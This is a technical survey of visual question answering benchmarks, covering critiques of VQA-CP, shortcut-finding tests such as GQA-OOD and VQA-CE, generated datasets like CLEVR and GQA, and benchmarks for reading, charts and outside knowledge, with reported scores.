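Results from HINT and SCR seemed to show that models do better on VQA-CP when they learn to use the right parts of the image. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* by giving both methods bad guidance. In one version they reversed the human importance scores, so that the model learned to rely on the regions people had ignored. In another they assigned importance at random. The baseline was UpDn, a widely used model that detects objects in the photograph and weights them according to the question.

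| Guidance | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn baseline) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant regions | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random regions, chosen once | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random regions, changing during training | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between the kinds of guidance were not statistically significant. Versions of the same method also got mostly the same questions right and wrong, with an overlap of at least 89%.

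Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to forgetting. Any extra training objective that disturbs what a model has learned also makes it rely less on the training frequencies, which raises its score on VQA-CP. UpDn got 84.0% on its own training questions, while the HINT versions got 71–74%. On VQA v2, where the frequencies still apply in the test, HINT lowered the score from 64.4% to 61.3%. To test the explanation, the researchers dropped the regions and added a penalty that pushes the scores of all answers towards zero, whether right or wrong. With the penalty applied to just 1% of the training questions, the model scored 48.9% on VQA-CP v2.

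Models given human guidance relied on relevant regions more often than models given false guidance, but even with HINT, only about 30% of the correct answers depended mainly on one of the three most relevant regions. The test score did not reflect the improvement, so researchers could not use it to tell good guidance from bad.

### Scoring well by guessing backwards

A model can also do well on VQA-CP by learning the training frequencies and then reversing them. Suppose that 90% of the answers to some type of question are "yes" in training and 10% are "yes" in the test. A program that never receives the image and guesses "yes" 90% of the time is right with probability

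0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

Now let the program weight each answer by one divided by its training frequency. After rescaling, it guesses "yes" 10% of the time and "no" 90% of the time, and is right with probability

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82

One program scores 18% and the other 82%, although neither uses the image or anything about the question except its type. On new questions with the same answer frequencies as the training set, the two scores would swap.

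Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, tried both kinds of guessing on the real data. Three of them had also written the study of false guidance, so the two critiques are not fully independent, though the experiments differ. They held out 8,000 of the training questions to measure how well each method did when the frequencies had not changed. The table combines their results with published VQA-CP v2 scores, in percent. The last column is blank where no one had published that figure.

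| Method | Test, all | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Test, other | Held-out training questions, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn baseline | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 64.73 |
| RUBi | 47.11 | 68.65 | 20.28 | 43.18 | |
| Learned-Mixin with penalty | 52.01 | 72.58 | 31.12 | 46.97 | |
| Random guessing by training frequency | 10.44 | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 | 37.62 |
| Random guessing, inverted | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 24.35 |
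| UpDn, top answer ruled out | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 30.90 |
| UpDn, random-image penalty | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 54.24 |

Inverted guessing beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. Always ruling out UpDn's top-ranked answer nearly doubled its yes/no score. Both tricks either don't help or lower the score on "other" questions, because there are too many possible answers. RUBi likewise improved greatly on yes/no and number questions but did no better than its own baseline on "other" questions.

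Teney and colleagues criticise three common practices. Many methods relied on knowing how the split works, sometimes by using the question types that define it. Many researchers also chose settings, or when to stop training, by the test score, because VQA-CP has no validation set. Clark and colleagues tuned their penalty this way, which they called an important caveat. Choosing by test score favours whatever reverses the frequencies, even if nobody intends it. Finally, researchers checked that a method did no harm on ordinary data by retraining the model on VQA v2, where "yes" and "no" are about equally common, so there is little to reverse.

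The last row of the table shows the third problem. Its method trains the model to avoid the correct answer when the question comes with a random photograph. With a strong setting, the model beat the published methods on the test but lost 10.5 points on the held-out questions. When the researchers retrained it on VQA v2 in the usual way, it lost only 2.7. A weaker setting raised the "other" score by about two points on the test and lowered it by about as much on held-out questions, which the researchers see as a possible sign of real improvement. They recommend testing the same trained model on both kinds of data and focusing on "other" questions.

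### Tests that leave the training data alone

GQA-OOD and VQA-CE keep the ordinary training set and compare how well models answer easy-to-guess and hard-to-guess questions. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues built GQA-OOD from GQA, a dataset of photographs with machine-written questions, in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (2020). They object that VQA-CP's artificial shifts do not reflect real tendencies and encourage methods that work only on that split.

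GQA's annotations group questions by what they ask about, such as the colour of a rose. Within each group, GQA-OOD separates common answers (the head) from rare ones (the tail), counting an answer as rare if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the group's average answer. The same answer can therefore be common in one group and rare in another. For example, "red" is common for roses but rare for violets. The benchmark also has a validation set with rare answers, so researchers don't have to tune their methods on the test set.

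On GQA-OOD, a question-only model scored 34.8% on the head (common answers) and 24.0% on the tail (rare answers). UpDn scored 49.1% and 42.1%, and LXMERT, a larger model with extra pretraining, scored 57.7% and 49.8%. The methods that had done well on VQA-CP did badly. Learned-Mixin, which had scored 52.0% on VQA-CP v2 with its penalty, scored 32.2% on the GQA-OOD tail, ten points below the UpDn model it was meant to improve, even though Kervadec and colleagues left out the penalty because the method did better on GQA without it. It also did worse than UpDn on the head. The tail of the final test has only 1,063 questions, so small differences mean little, but ten points is well beyond the margin of error.

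Kervadec and colleagues also tested a model that received GQA's own list of the objects in each photograph instead of an object detector's output. Its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. The other models therefore probably favoured common answers partly because they failed to recognise what was in the photographs. If a model can't identify the colour of a flower, its best guess is the most common colour.

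Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, looked for shortcuts that combine the question with the image. They listed the words in each VQA v2 training question and the objects a detector found in the image, then searched for combinations that often go with one answer. For example, "what" and "sport" in the question and a racket in the image predict "tennis", which was right for 98% of the 667 matching training items. The rule fails when the question is about people playing another sport, such as soccer, in the background. The search found about 1.12 million rules, about 90% of which combine words and objects. A program that used only these rules scored 42.26% on VQA v2, close to the 44.12% of a question-only network.

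The VQA-CE benchmark is the set of 63,298 validation questions for which every matching rule gives the wrong answer. Any model trained on VQA v2 can be tested on it without retraining. UpDn scored 63.52% on the full validation set and 33.91% on these counterexamples. ViLBERT, a model pretrained on images with captions, scored 67.77% and 39.24%. For some rules, both models gave the rule's answer every time. When a question contained "what", "this" and "sport" and the photograph contained a skateboard, they answered "skateboarding" in all 31 cases, although the correct answer was different in four of them.

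Shortcuts may account for only part of the 30-point fall, because questions that defeat every simple rule are probably harder and more ambiguous than average. A model that used no shortcuts would lose points on them too. This problem affects the comparison between training methods less, because they were all tested on the same questions. Of the seven methods Dancette and colleagues tested, none gained more than 0.50 points on the counterexamples, and one that scored 58.95% on VQA-CP v2 lost ten points on the full validation set.

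### The case for grounding

These results weaken the evidence for methods that steer models towards relevant regions, but the idea behind them may still be right. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) added other goals to HINT's goal of matching human judgments of importance, such as answering correctly from the relevant regions alone and being uncertain when only irrelevant ones remain. This improved accuracy on ordinary questions and on questions with changed answer frequencies, but not when they replaced the human guidance with random guidance. However, their measures of whether a model was "right for the right reasons" predicted its accuracy under changed frequencies no better than its ordinary accuracy did.

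Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that earlier tests of these methods were unfair because the models often didn't receive the relevant information. In their GQA experiments, the object detector had captured everything needed for only 30% of the training questions. If a detector mistakes a cow for a horse, pointing the model to that region doesn't help it learn about cows. Reich and Schultz added the missing information during training, then tested on questions with changed answer frequencies, using only those for which the detector had found everything needed. UpDn's score rose from 55.92% to 62.54% with the added information alone, to 64.17% with HINT as well, and to 68.84% with VisFIS instead of HINT.

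So accurate guidance can help considerably, at least with VisFIS. But the added information came from human annotations, which are rarely available in practice. The 30% figure also may not apply to VQA-CP, so it is unclear how much of the earlier failure it explains.

Reich and Schultz (2024) also showed, in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, that VQA-CP does not require a model to use the right regions. They tested whether correct answers depended on the relevant objects, using questions for which people had marked the relevant regions. On VQA-CP v2, UpDn answered 14.16% of the questions correctly while relying on these objects and 36.15% correctly without doing so. For LXMERT the shares were 11.30% and 39.81%. Both models therefore got most of their correct answers without relying on the marked objects, though gaps in the annotations may explain some of these cases. Changing the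 answer frequencies for each question type removes one shortcut but leaves others, such as the link between a racket and "tennis".

### Models that did not train on the dataset

VQA-CP works only if researchers control a model's training data. This was already difficult in 2019. Dancette and colleagues reported no VQA-CP score for ViLBERT because its pretraining had used balanced data, and Reich and Schultz had to pretrain LXMERT again for each split. Repeating the pretraining of a current vision-language model would be impractical because it uses a large part of the web. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj wrote in 2025 that drops in score on VQA-CP directly reveal shortcut learning, but that is true only for models that learned from its training split.

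For a model that wasn't trained on the VQA-CP training split, the VQA-CP test is a third of the merged questions with unusual answer frequencies. A low score isn't evidence that such a model relies on priors, because the program that made the split did not sort answers by how typical they are in the world. It may have put questions about yellow things in the test and questions about purple things in training. GQA-OOD and VQA-CE are more useful for these models because they separate common answers from rare ones, and what is common in their photographs is often common on the web too. However, each still uses the statistics of one dataset, and a general-purpose model has its own priors.

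Newer benchmarks are designed to match or measure the model's priors. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) introduces ViLP, which has 300 questions with three images each. One image fits the answer that the wording suggests, and two contradict it. In one of the two test settings, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, an open model from Meta, scored 91.67% on the images that fit and 64.00% on those that didn't. The comparison needs no retraining, but the benchmark's builders had to guess which answers models would be biased toward.

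ViSiP-Bench, from *Seeing is Believing* (2026), first gives each model a question with a blank image and records the answer. It then supplies the real image and measures how often the model repeats its first answer, using only the questions for which that answer was wrong. Each model is therefore scored on a somewhat different set of questions, which accounts better for each model's habits but complicates comparisons between models.

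*Believing Is Seeing* (2026) comes closest to the original idea of changing the priors, but does so through the prompt. It used about 420 items from WHOOPS, a set of deliberately strange pictures, and put text before the question to strengthen or weaken the expected answer. Without this text, the three models tested favored the answer that matched the image 73–74% of the time. Text that weakened the prior raised this only to 76–79%, while text that strengthened it lowered it to 16–19%. The image and question stayed the same, so the added text caused the change. However, the experiment can't show whether the text strengthened a prior or the models simply trusted the prompt, which is a different mistake from answering "tennis" out of habit.

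## Questions generated by computer

Pairing photographs or re-dividing a dataset can only reduce the patterns that people introduce when they write questions. A benchmark builder can avoid most of these patterns by having a program generate the image, question and answer. The builder then knows every object in the image and the steps that lead to each answer, and controls how often each answer occurs. A program could list the contents of the clip-art scenes in VQA v1, but people still wrote the questions.

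### How CLEVR makes a question

The best-known test of this kind is *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016). The name is pronounced "clever", after Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching it.

CLEVR has 100,000 computer-rendered images, each showing three to ten objects. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, small or large, made of shiny metal or matte rubber, in one of eight colours, which gives 96 possible kinds. A program places the objects at random but keeps each one at least partly visible. Common sense doesn't help with these scenes, since everyday experience gives no clue to the colour of a rubber cylinder.

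For each image, the program keeps a *scene graph*, a list of the objects with their attributes, positions and relations to one another. Each question is also a short program that runs on the scene graph and returns the answer, using a few kinds of step. *Filter* keeps the objects with a certain size, colour, material or shape. *Relate* finds the objects to the left of, to the right of, behind or in front of another object. Other steps count objects, look up an attribute or compare two values.

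The questions belong to 90 families. Each family has one program with blanks in it and about four ways of wording the question, some written by paid workers. To make a question, the generator picks a family, fills in the blanks and runs the program.

Many ways of filling in the blanks give bad questions. "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" has no single answer if several cubes are to the right of the sphere. If the scene has only one cube, the words about the sphere are unnecessary. The generator checks each choice against the scene graph and drops those that would cause either problem. It then uses rejection sampling, discarding some candidate questions so that the answers within each family are about equally common. This left nearly a million questions, about 854,000 of them unique.

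### One question, step by step

In an example from the paper, a small brown cube stands at the front, a grey cylinder behind it and a large brown cube at the back. The question is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" Its program runs as follows:

1. *Scene* returns all three objects.
2. *Filter shape: cylinder* keeps the grey cylinder.
3. *Unique* checks that exactly one object is left.
4. *Relate: behind* returns everything behind the cylinder, which is only the large cube.
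5. *Filter shape: cube* keeps the large cube.
6. *Unique* checks again that one object is left.
7. *Query color* returns "brown".

If *count* replaces the last two steps, the program answers "How many cubes are behind the cylinder?" with 1. To check whether the cube and the cylinder have the same colour, a program looks up both colours, compares them and returns "no".

Because the questions are programs, researchers can also measure how easy it is to get one right by accident. Johnson and colleagues removed steps from each program and ran it again to find the shortest version that still gave the right answer. In the example, both cubes are brown, so a system that ignores the cylinder and answers only "What color is the cube?" still gets full credit. On questions about an object's attributes, the models' error rates rose with the length of this shortest version but not with the length of the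 full question.

### The first results

*Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (Hudson and Manning, 2018) collects scores by question type, and the table gives some of them in percent. The human scores are based on the majority answer of three workers to each of 5,500 questions.

| Who answers | All | Count | Exist | Compare numbers | Look up an attribute | Compare attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
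| Most common answer for the question type | 41.8 | 34.6 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 36.0 | 51.3 |
| Question-only model | 46.8 | 41.7 | 61.1 | 69.8 | 36.8 | 51.8 |
| Simple model with the image | 52.3 | 43.7 | 65.2 | 67.1 | 49.3 | 53.0 |
| Stacked attention | 73.2 | 59.7 | 77.9 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 70.8 |
| People | 92.6 | 86.7 | 96.6 | 86.5 | 95.0 | 96.0 |

The sampling removed nearly all the language priors from questions about attributes. A question-only model named the right colour about 12% of the time and the right shape 33% of the time, which is chance level for eight colours and three shapes. The model still did better than chance on questions about whether an object exists, perhaps because a longer description such as "large red cube" fits fewer objects, so the answer is more often "no". The generator also could not make all counts equally common, because each scene has at most ten objects.

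Scores by question type revealed a weakness that an overall score would have hidden. Stacked attention was good at finding an object and naming its colour or shape. But in the 2016 experiments, every model scored about 50%, the chance level, when asked whether two objects shared an attribute. Johnson and colleagues suggested that the models had no way to remember one object while examining another. A version of stacked attention with a larger final stage, shown in the table, scored 70.8% on these questions.

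The CLEVR paper reports a shortcut in the questions about position. If a scene has one purple cube and it stands near the front, a system can find "the purple cube in front of the yellow sphere" without finding the sphere. To identify such questions, the researchers reran each question's program with "in front of" redefined as "in the front half of the image", and did the same for the other directions. When they left out the questions whose answers stayed the same, stacked attention did significantly worse on questions about attributes, and no model did better than always giving the most common answer on questions about whether something exists.

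### Systems that passed people

*Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) presented the first system to beat the human score on CLEVR, five months after the benchmark's release. One network translated each question into a program, and a small network for each step carried the program out on the image. The system scored 96.9% after learning from the correct programs for all 700,000 training questions, and 95.4% with only 18,000 of those programs.

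*FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) used no programs and scored 97.7%. Its image network produces many feature maps, which are grids of numbers recording where some visual feature occurs. For each map, a network that processes the question calculates two numbers, γ and β, which adjust every value in the map:

new value = γ × old value + β

The feature has no effect on the answer if γ is zero and a larger effect if γ is large. The question can thus change how the model processes the image.

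The MAC network of Hudson and Manning reached 98.9% accuracy on CLEVR in March 2018. It has a chain of 12 identical stages, each of which selects some words of the question, retrieves the matching information from the image and updates a memory. In one of the paper's examples, a shorter version of MAC shifts its attention from a tiny blue block to the sphere in front of it, and then to a purple cylinder. MAC scored 97.1% on counting questions, ten points higher than people.

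*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) raised the score on CLEVR to 99.8%. One network lists the objects in the image with their attributes and positions, another translates the question into a program, and ordinary code runs the program on that list. The question network trained first on only 270 correct programs, three from each question family, and then on questions and answers alone. The image network learned from 4,000 labelled images. The system works so well partly because it reverses the steps CLEVR's generator used to make the data. Johnson and colleagues had warned in 2016 that accuracy on CLEVR is "not an end goal in itself", since a system with built-in knowledge of CLEVR's world could do well there and fail elsewhere.

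### New combinations and questions from people

Two related tests measured how far this ability extended beyond CLEVR's own questions. For one, the Compositional Generalization Test (CoGenT), Johnson and colleagues generated data under two conditions. In condition A, cubes are always grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are always red, green, purple or cyan. In condition B, the two shapes swap colours, and spheres can have any colour in both. Researchers train a model on condition A and test it on both conditions.

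In 2017, Johnson and colleagues created CLEVR-Humans by asking workers to write questions about CLEVR images that would be hard for a "smart robot". They kept the roughly 32,000 questions that at least two of three other workers could answer. The questions need no outside knowledge, but their wording is more varied than CLEVR's, as in "What shape is reflecting in the large cube?" Some require reasoning that CLEVR's programs can't express, such as finding the object with a unique shape.

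The table gives scores in percent. The last column gives scores for models trained further on about 18,000 of the human questions. A dash means the papers do not report a score.

| Model | CLEVR | CoGenT, condition A | CoGenT, condition B | CLEVR-Humans | CLEVR-Humans, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 46.8 | 55.2 | 50.9 | 27.5 | 36.5 |
| Stacked attention | 73.2 | 80.3 | 68.7 | 50.4 | 57.6 |
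| Program generator (18,000 programs) | 95.4 | 96.6 | 73.7 | 54.0 | 66.6 |
| FiLM | 97.7 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 56.6 | 75.9 |
| MAC | 98.9 | – | – | 57.4 | 81.5 |
| Neural-symbolic system | 99.8 | 99.8 | 63.9 | – | 67.8 |

The system with the best CLEVR score scored lowest on condition B among the trained-image models. Yi and colleagues traced this to the image network, which had learned to tell shapes apart by colour. When they gave the shape recogniser greyscale images, the score on condition B rose to 98.4%. The rest of the system had learned nothing specific to condition A. Because the system's parts are separate, they could find and repair the faulty one.

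Further training on the new colours improved the other models' accuracy on them but lowered it on the old colours. After FiLM was trained on 30,000 questions from condition B, its accuracy rose to 96.9% on that condition but fell from 98.3% to 80.8% on condition A. The model had probably replaced at least some of its old colour-shape associations with new ones.

On CLEVR-Humans, the scores of FiLM, MAC and the program generator differed by less than four points before further training and by nearly 15 after it. The program generator has a fixed set of steps and does badly when a question requires one that it lacks. FiLM and MAC have no such set, so they could adapt more. They still made errors that are hard to explain as misperception. For example, FiLM answered "rubber" when asked which shape would be most common if all the cubes were removed.

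*CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) kept CLEVR's images and vocabulary but recombined the parts of its questions. CLEVR has phrases such as "another cube that is the same size as the brown cube" and questions that compare two objects, but it never uses such a phrase in a comparison. CLOSURE has seven sets of questions with new combinations like this one. MAC lost 15–35% of its accuracy on six of them, measured against the most similar CLEVR questions. The neural-symbolic system kept 95% or more on the four sets without "and" or "or", but fell to 33–70% on the other three because its question network wrote the wrong programs.

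Given 36 examples of each kind of question, along with the correct programs, the neural-symbolic system scored essentially 100% on all seven sets. It could already do the reasoning and had failed only at translating the unfamiliar questions into programs. CLEVR's ordinary test did not reveal this weakness because its questions come from the same 90 families as the training questions.

### GQA

*GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) applies CLEVR's method to 113,018 photographs from Visual Genome, a collection in which people had marked the objects, their attributes and their relations. Hudson and Manning cleaned up these scene graphs, merged different names for the same thing and removed doubtful relations. Their generator then produced about 22 million questions from 524 patterns, more than half of which they derived from questions in VQA v1. A pattern can include long descriptions, as in "Who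 is looking at the animal that is wearing the red coat?" For questions with the answer "no", the generator picks something that is plausible in the scene but not there.

Photographs bring back the language priors that random shapes avoid, since most tomatoes, for example, are red. To reduce these priors, Hudson and Manning grouped questions by the kind of answer, such as colour, and then by subject as well, such as the colour of apples. Within each group, they discarded questions with common answers until rarer answers made up a larger share, but kept the answers in the same order of frequency. This left 1.7 million questions and raised the entropy of the answers by 72%.

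Unlike VQA-CP, GQA was not designed to make priors useless. The GQA paper argued that an educated guess is a legitimate strategy when nothing better is available, and that reversing the answer frequencies between training and test may unfairly punish models for learning real tendencies. GQA-OOD later used GQA's remaining imbalance to compare models' accuracy on common and rare answers.

On GQA, a question-only model scored 41.07% and MAC scored 54.06%, compared with 89.3% for people. MAC had been almost perfect on CLEVR a year earlier, so its reasoning over clean shapes did not carry over to cluttered photographs with a much larger vocabulary. Questions in both datasets use the same kinds of reasoning steps, so much of the gap probably comes from recognising what is in the photographs, though the datasets also differ in language.

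### Measures besides accuracy

GQA's programs allow five further measures:

- **Consistency** checks whether a model contradicts itself. If an apple is red, the answers to "Is the apple red?" and "Is the apple green?" follow. For each question the model got right, the program finds the other questions whose answers follow from it and calculates the model's accuracy on those. The consistency score is the average over all such questions. Accuracy gives credit for a lucky guess even if the model contradicts it on the next question.
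- **Validity** is the share of answers of the right kind, such as a colour for a question about colour. Accuracy treats "green" and "table" as equally wrong answers to a question about a red apple.
- **Plausibility** is the share of answers that make sense for the subject. An answer counts if it occurs with that subject at least once in the dataset, so "green" is plausible for an apple and "purple" is not.
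- **Distribution** compares how often the model gives each answer with how often each is correct, using a chi-square statistic. Lower is better. It exposes a model that gives only the common answers, which can still have reasonable accuracy.
- **Grounding** applies to models with attention, and measures how much of the attention falls on the region that the question or answer refers to. It can reveal a correct answer from a model that was attending to the wrong part of the image.

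| Measure | Question-only model | MAC | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.07 | 54.06 | 89.3 |
| Consistency | 68.68 | 81.59 | 98.4 |
| Validity | 96.39 | 96.16 | 98.9 |
| Plausibility | 87.30 | 84.48 | 97.2 |
| Distribution (lower is better) | 17.93 | 5.34 | – |
| Grounding | – | 82.24 | – |

Consistency is the most useful of these metrics. After answering a question correctly, MAC got about one in five of the follow-up questions wrong, while people almost never did. MAC's score should be compared with the question-only model's 68.68%, however, because a model can give consistent answers without seeing the image.

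Validity and plausibility don't depend on the image, and the question-only model scored slightly higher than MAC on both. The two measures help separate reasonable wrong answers from nonsensical ones, but a high score isn't evidence that a model uses the image. Plausibility is also unreliable for rare objects, which have few recorded attributes.

Grounding comes closest to measuring whether a model used the image, but the score depends on how the model divides up the image. It fell to 43% when the model used a coarse grid instead of detected objects. A model can also attend to the right region and then ignore it in later layers, a problem with attention that the HINT paper had reported.

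### Exact diagnosis and narrow mastery

Generated tests are useful because they show where a model fails. On VQA v1, a wrong answer to a "How many" question could come from poor recognition, poor counting or an unusual opinion among the ten annotators. Each CLEVR question has one correct answer and a known list of steps, so researchers could tell that 2016 models recognised attributes but could not compare them. Researchers could also change the data to test an explanation, as Yi and colleagues did with the greyscale images.

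One criticism of computer-generated questions is that their regularity makes them easy to master. CLEVR has 28 possible answers and 90 question structures, which its 700,000 training questions cover thoroughly. *DDRprog* (2018), which introduced another successful CLEVR system, notes that CLEVR had seemed hard but clever designs quickly solved it, and suggests that this might be a reason to return to natural images.

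GQA's language is broader, but still narrower than what people write. Its vocabulary covers 88.8% of the questions in the VQA dataset and 70.6% of the answers. MAC scored 52.1% on VQA after training only on GQA, against 68.3% after training on VQA itself. Hudson and Manning took the 52.1% as a sign that GQA's questions are realistic. It is a respectable score for a model that had never trained on human questions, but a simple model trained on VQA scored 51.6%.

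Failure on a generated test is stronger evidence than success about how well a model will handle photographs. A model that can't determine whether two plain cubes have the same colour will probably have trouble comparing objects in photographs too, but one that can may have learned only to compare objects like CLEVR's.

### Generated tests for general-purpose models

Researchers returned to generated images to test vision-language models, which had not been trained for a single benchmark. In *BYO-Eval*, Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni (2025) render chess and poker scenes and change one or two factors in small steps while keeping everything else the same, a method they compare to an eye examination. To test counting under blur, for example, they combine one to four objects with five levels of blur and make several images of each combination, often five or ten. Any change in the score should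 then come from the number of objects or the blur.

They examined two models closely, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, both well behind the leading models of December 2026. GPT-4.1 counted up to five chess pieces very accurately. With more objects, it counted slightly too many chess pieces and far too few cards. A single counting score would have averaged these opposite errors. Both models counted too many objects as blur increased and too few when cards overlapped.

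Another test asked for the position of one piece on a four-by-four board. Llama 4 Scout consistently gave rows and columns that the board did not have, probably because it assumed a standard eight-by-eight chessboard. These errors resemble those on altered chessboards and flags, but here the researchers could set the size of the board directly.

Results on rendered chess pieces may not apply to photographs, so Arnould and colleagues compared models' predictions on real and rendered images, using a sample of 80 images. The correlation was above 0.9 for six of the eight models they tested. That supports the method for these scenes, but a kitchen or a street would be a harder test because chess sets and playing cards are easier to render realistically.

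The other advantage of generation is that researchers can make new items after a model is trained, so those items can't have contaminated its training. But new items from a public generator still follow its rules, and developers can train models on the same generator's output. *Reason-RFT* (2025) trained vision-language models on arithmetic questions about CLEVR-style blocks, rewarding each correct count. It tested whether the skill extended further with 1,000 items that had more varied 3D objects and a new type of question combining addition and subtraction.

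Such training can raise a score with little change to the model. *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting* (2025) found that vision-language models had trouble counting even up to nine, and that retraining only the output layer raised accuracy on synthetic images by up to 21%. The output layer can't improve how the model processes the image, so the gain must come from better use of information the model already had. The gain may apply mainly to images like those in the training set.

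## Questions that need reading, outside knowledge or expertise

While some researchers used generated questions to gain exact control over a small, simple world, others extended VQA to skills that everyday photographs and simple questions had not tested. The best entry in the 2018 VQA Challenge scored 72.41%, but most of the questions were easy. *OK-VQA* (Marino, Rastegari and colleagues, 2019) reports that, according to workers' age judgements for the 2015 dataset, people aged ten or younger could answer more than 78% of the rated questions.

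### Questions from blind people

The people who wrote questions for the VQA dataset could see the photographs and did not need the answers. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) instead used questions that blind people had asked through the phone application of Bigham and colleagues. Over four years, 11,045 users had taken photographs and recorded 72,205 spoken questions about them. The researchers kept only questions that users had agreed to share. Workers transcribed the recordings, and the researchers removed anything that could identify a person, such as faces and addressed mail. Ten workers answered each of the 31,173 remaining questions.

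The most common question in VizWiz is "What is this?", which one user asked about a ten-euro note. Others are more specific, such as "Is this air conditioner on fan, dehumidifier, or air conditioning?" Many photographs are blurred, badly lit or aimed at the wrong thing because the photographer could not check them. Some recordings started late, which produced questions such as "oven set to thanks?" For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the workers said the photograph was unsuitable or did not contain the answer. VizWiz therefore tests whether a system can tell when an image doesn't answer the question, which the VQA dataset hardly tested.

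Three leading models trained on VQA v2 scored only about 14% on VizWiz. They could choose only from the 3,000 most common answers in VQA v2, and just 824 of those are among the 3,000 most common in VizWiz. After further training on VizWiz, the best model scored 47.5%, compared with 75% for people. When the VizWiz questions are sorted by type of answer, 34.6% are unanswerable and 58.9% are "other". The model scored 77.6% on the unanswerable questions but only 29.4% on the "other" questions, so more than half of its overall score came from questions that had no answer. Blur probably made many of these easy to identify, since a classifier could predict them fairly well from the photograph alone.

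### Reading text in photographs and documents

*Towards VQA Models That Can Read* (Singh, Natarajan and colleagues, 2019) reports that up to 21% of the questions that blind users asked involved reading. The paper introduced TextVQA to test this skill, with 45,336 questions about 28,408 photographs from Open Images, a public collection. Most of the photographs come from categories that tend to contain text, such as billboards and whiteboards. Sighted workers had to write questions that required reading to answer. One question is "What does it say near the star on the tail of the plane?", and the answer is "jet".

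The model Pythia scored 68.71% on VQA v2 but 13.04% on TextVQA. It chose from a fixed list of answers, and even a perfect choice from the 8,000 most common would have scored only 48.46%. Singh and colleagues therefore added software that finds and transcribes the words in a photograph, and let the model either pick an answer from its list or copy one of these words. This raised the score to 26.56%, still far below the 85.01% that people scored. TextVQA answers were also hard to guess from the question alone. A model given only the question scored 8.09%, compared with 43% on VQA v2, because even the most common answer, "yes", is right for less than 5% of the questions.

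*DocVQA* (Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar, 2020) uses 12,767 images of pages filled with text, taken from an archive of tobacco, food, drug, chemical and fossil fuel industry documents, most of them from 1960 to 2000. Workers wrote 50,000 questions about the pages and copied the answers from them word for word. One question asks for the extension number on a voucher, and the answer is "(910) 741-0673".

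The best model in the DocVQA paper, BERT, never received the page image. It is a language model that read a transcript from commercial text-recognition software, and it scored 55.77%. The best VQA model was originally designed to use image features as well as the transcript, but its highest score, 24.81%, came from a version without features for the objects in the image. People scored 94.36%. BERT did badly when the answer depended on the layout. Asked for the underlined heading above a table, it answered with words from inside the table, while the VQA model got the heading right. DocVQA therefore mainly tests reading, and at first the transcription software did most of the visual processing.

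### Charts

To read a chart, a system must turn lengths, positions and colours into numbers and then calculate with them. *ChartQA* (Masry, Do and colleagues, 2022) uses charts from Statista, the Pew Research Center, Our World in Data and the OECD. Workers wrote 9,608 questions, and a language model generated another 23,111 from written summaries of the charts. One question is "Which year has the most divergent opinions about Brazil's economy?" Finding the answer, 2015, requires comparing two lines in every year and picking the year with the widest gap.

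The best model in the paper scored 51.84% overall, with 63.60% on the machine-written questions and 40.08% on the human-written ones. The marking rule accepts a number within 5% of the reference, which is reasonable for a value estimated from a bar but, applied literally to a year, would accept 1950 for 2015.

Later models did much better, partly because the charts in the test closely resemble those in the training set. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) tested this by rewriting 174 questions from ChartQA and two older chart datasets without changing the charts. The open model SPHINX V2's score fell from 63.2% to 28.7%, while the scores of the commercial models they tested hardly changed.

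Wang and colleagues built CharXiv from 2,323 charts in scientific preprints. For each chart, graduate students wrote a reasoning question, or chose or adapted one suggested by GPT-4V, and checked it. Each chart also has four simpler descriptive questions, one of which has no answer. On the reasoning questions, people scored 80.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 47.1%, and GPT-4o guessing without the chart scored 10.8%. People did much better than models at the simple task of counting all the labelled ticks on the two axes. They got 92.86% right and GPT-4o got 59.82%, while 20 of the 24 models tested scored below 10%. *ChartQAPro* (2025), a harder successor to ChartQA, adds dashboards, infographics, and questions that ask whether a claim about a chart is true.

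### Facts that are not in the image

For OK-VQA, Marino and colleagues asked workers to look at COCO photographs and write questions that need outside knowledge. One question, about a photograph of a teddy bear, is "Which American president is associated with the stuffed animal seen here?" The researchers threw out most of the 86,700 questions because they only asked for a count, made no sense or needed no outside knowledge. To weaken the language priors, they then limited how many questions could share the same most common answer, which left 14,055 questions.

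A question-only model scored 14.93%, and a strong VQA model of the time scored 26.41%. The second model's score rose to 27.84% with the addition of sentences from Wikipedia articles, which a program found by searching for words from the question and objects in the photograph.

*A-OKVQA* (Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2022) is a larger successor to OK-VQA, with about 25,000 questions, each with four options and written reasons for the answer. Answering them takes common sense more often than encyclopedic facts. One question is what a man standing by some bags in the street is waiting for, and the options are a skateboarder, a train, a delivery and a cab. No cab is visible, but a person can reach that answer by ruling out the other three.

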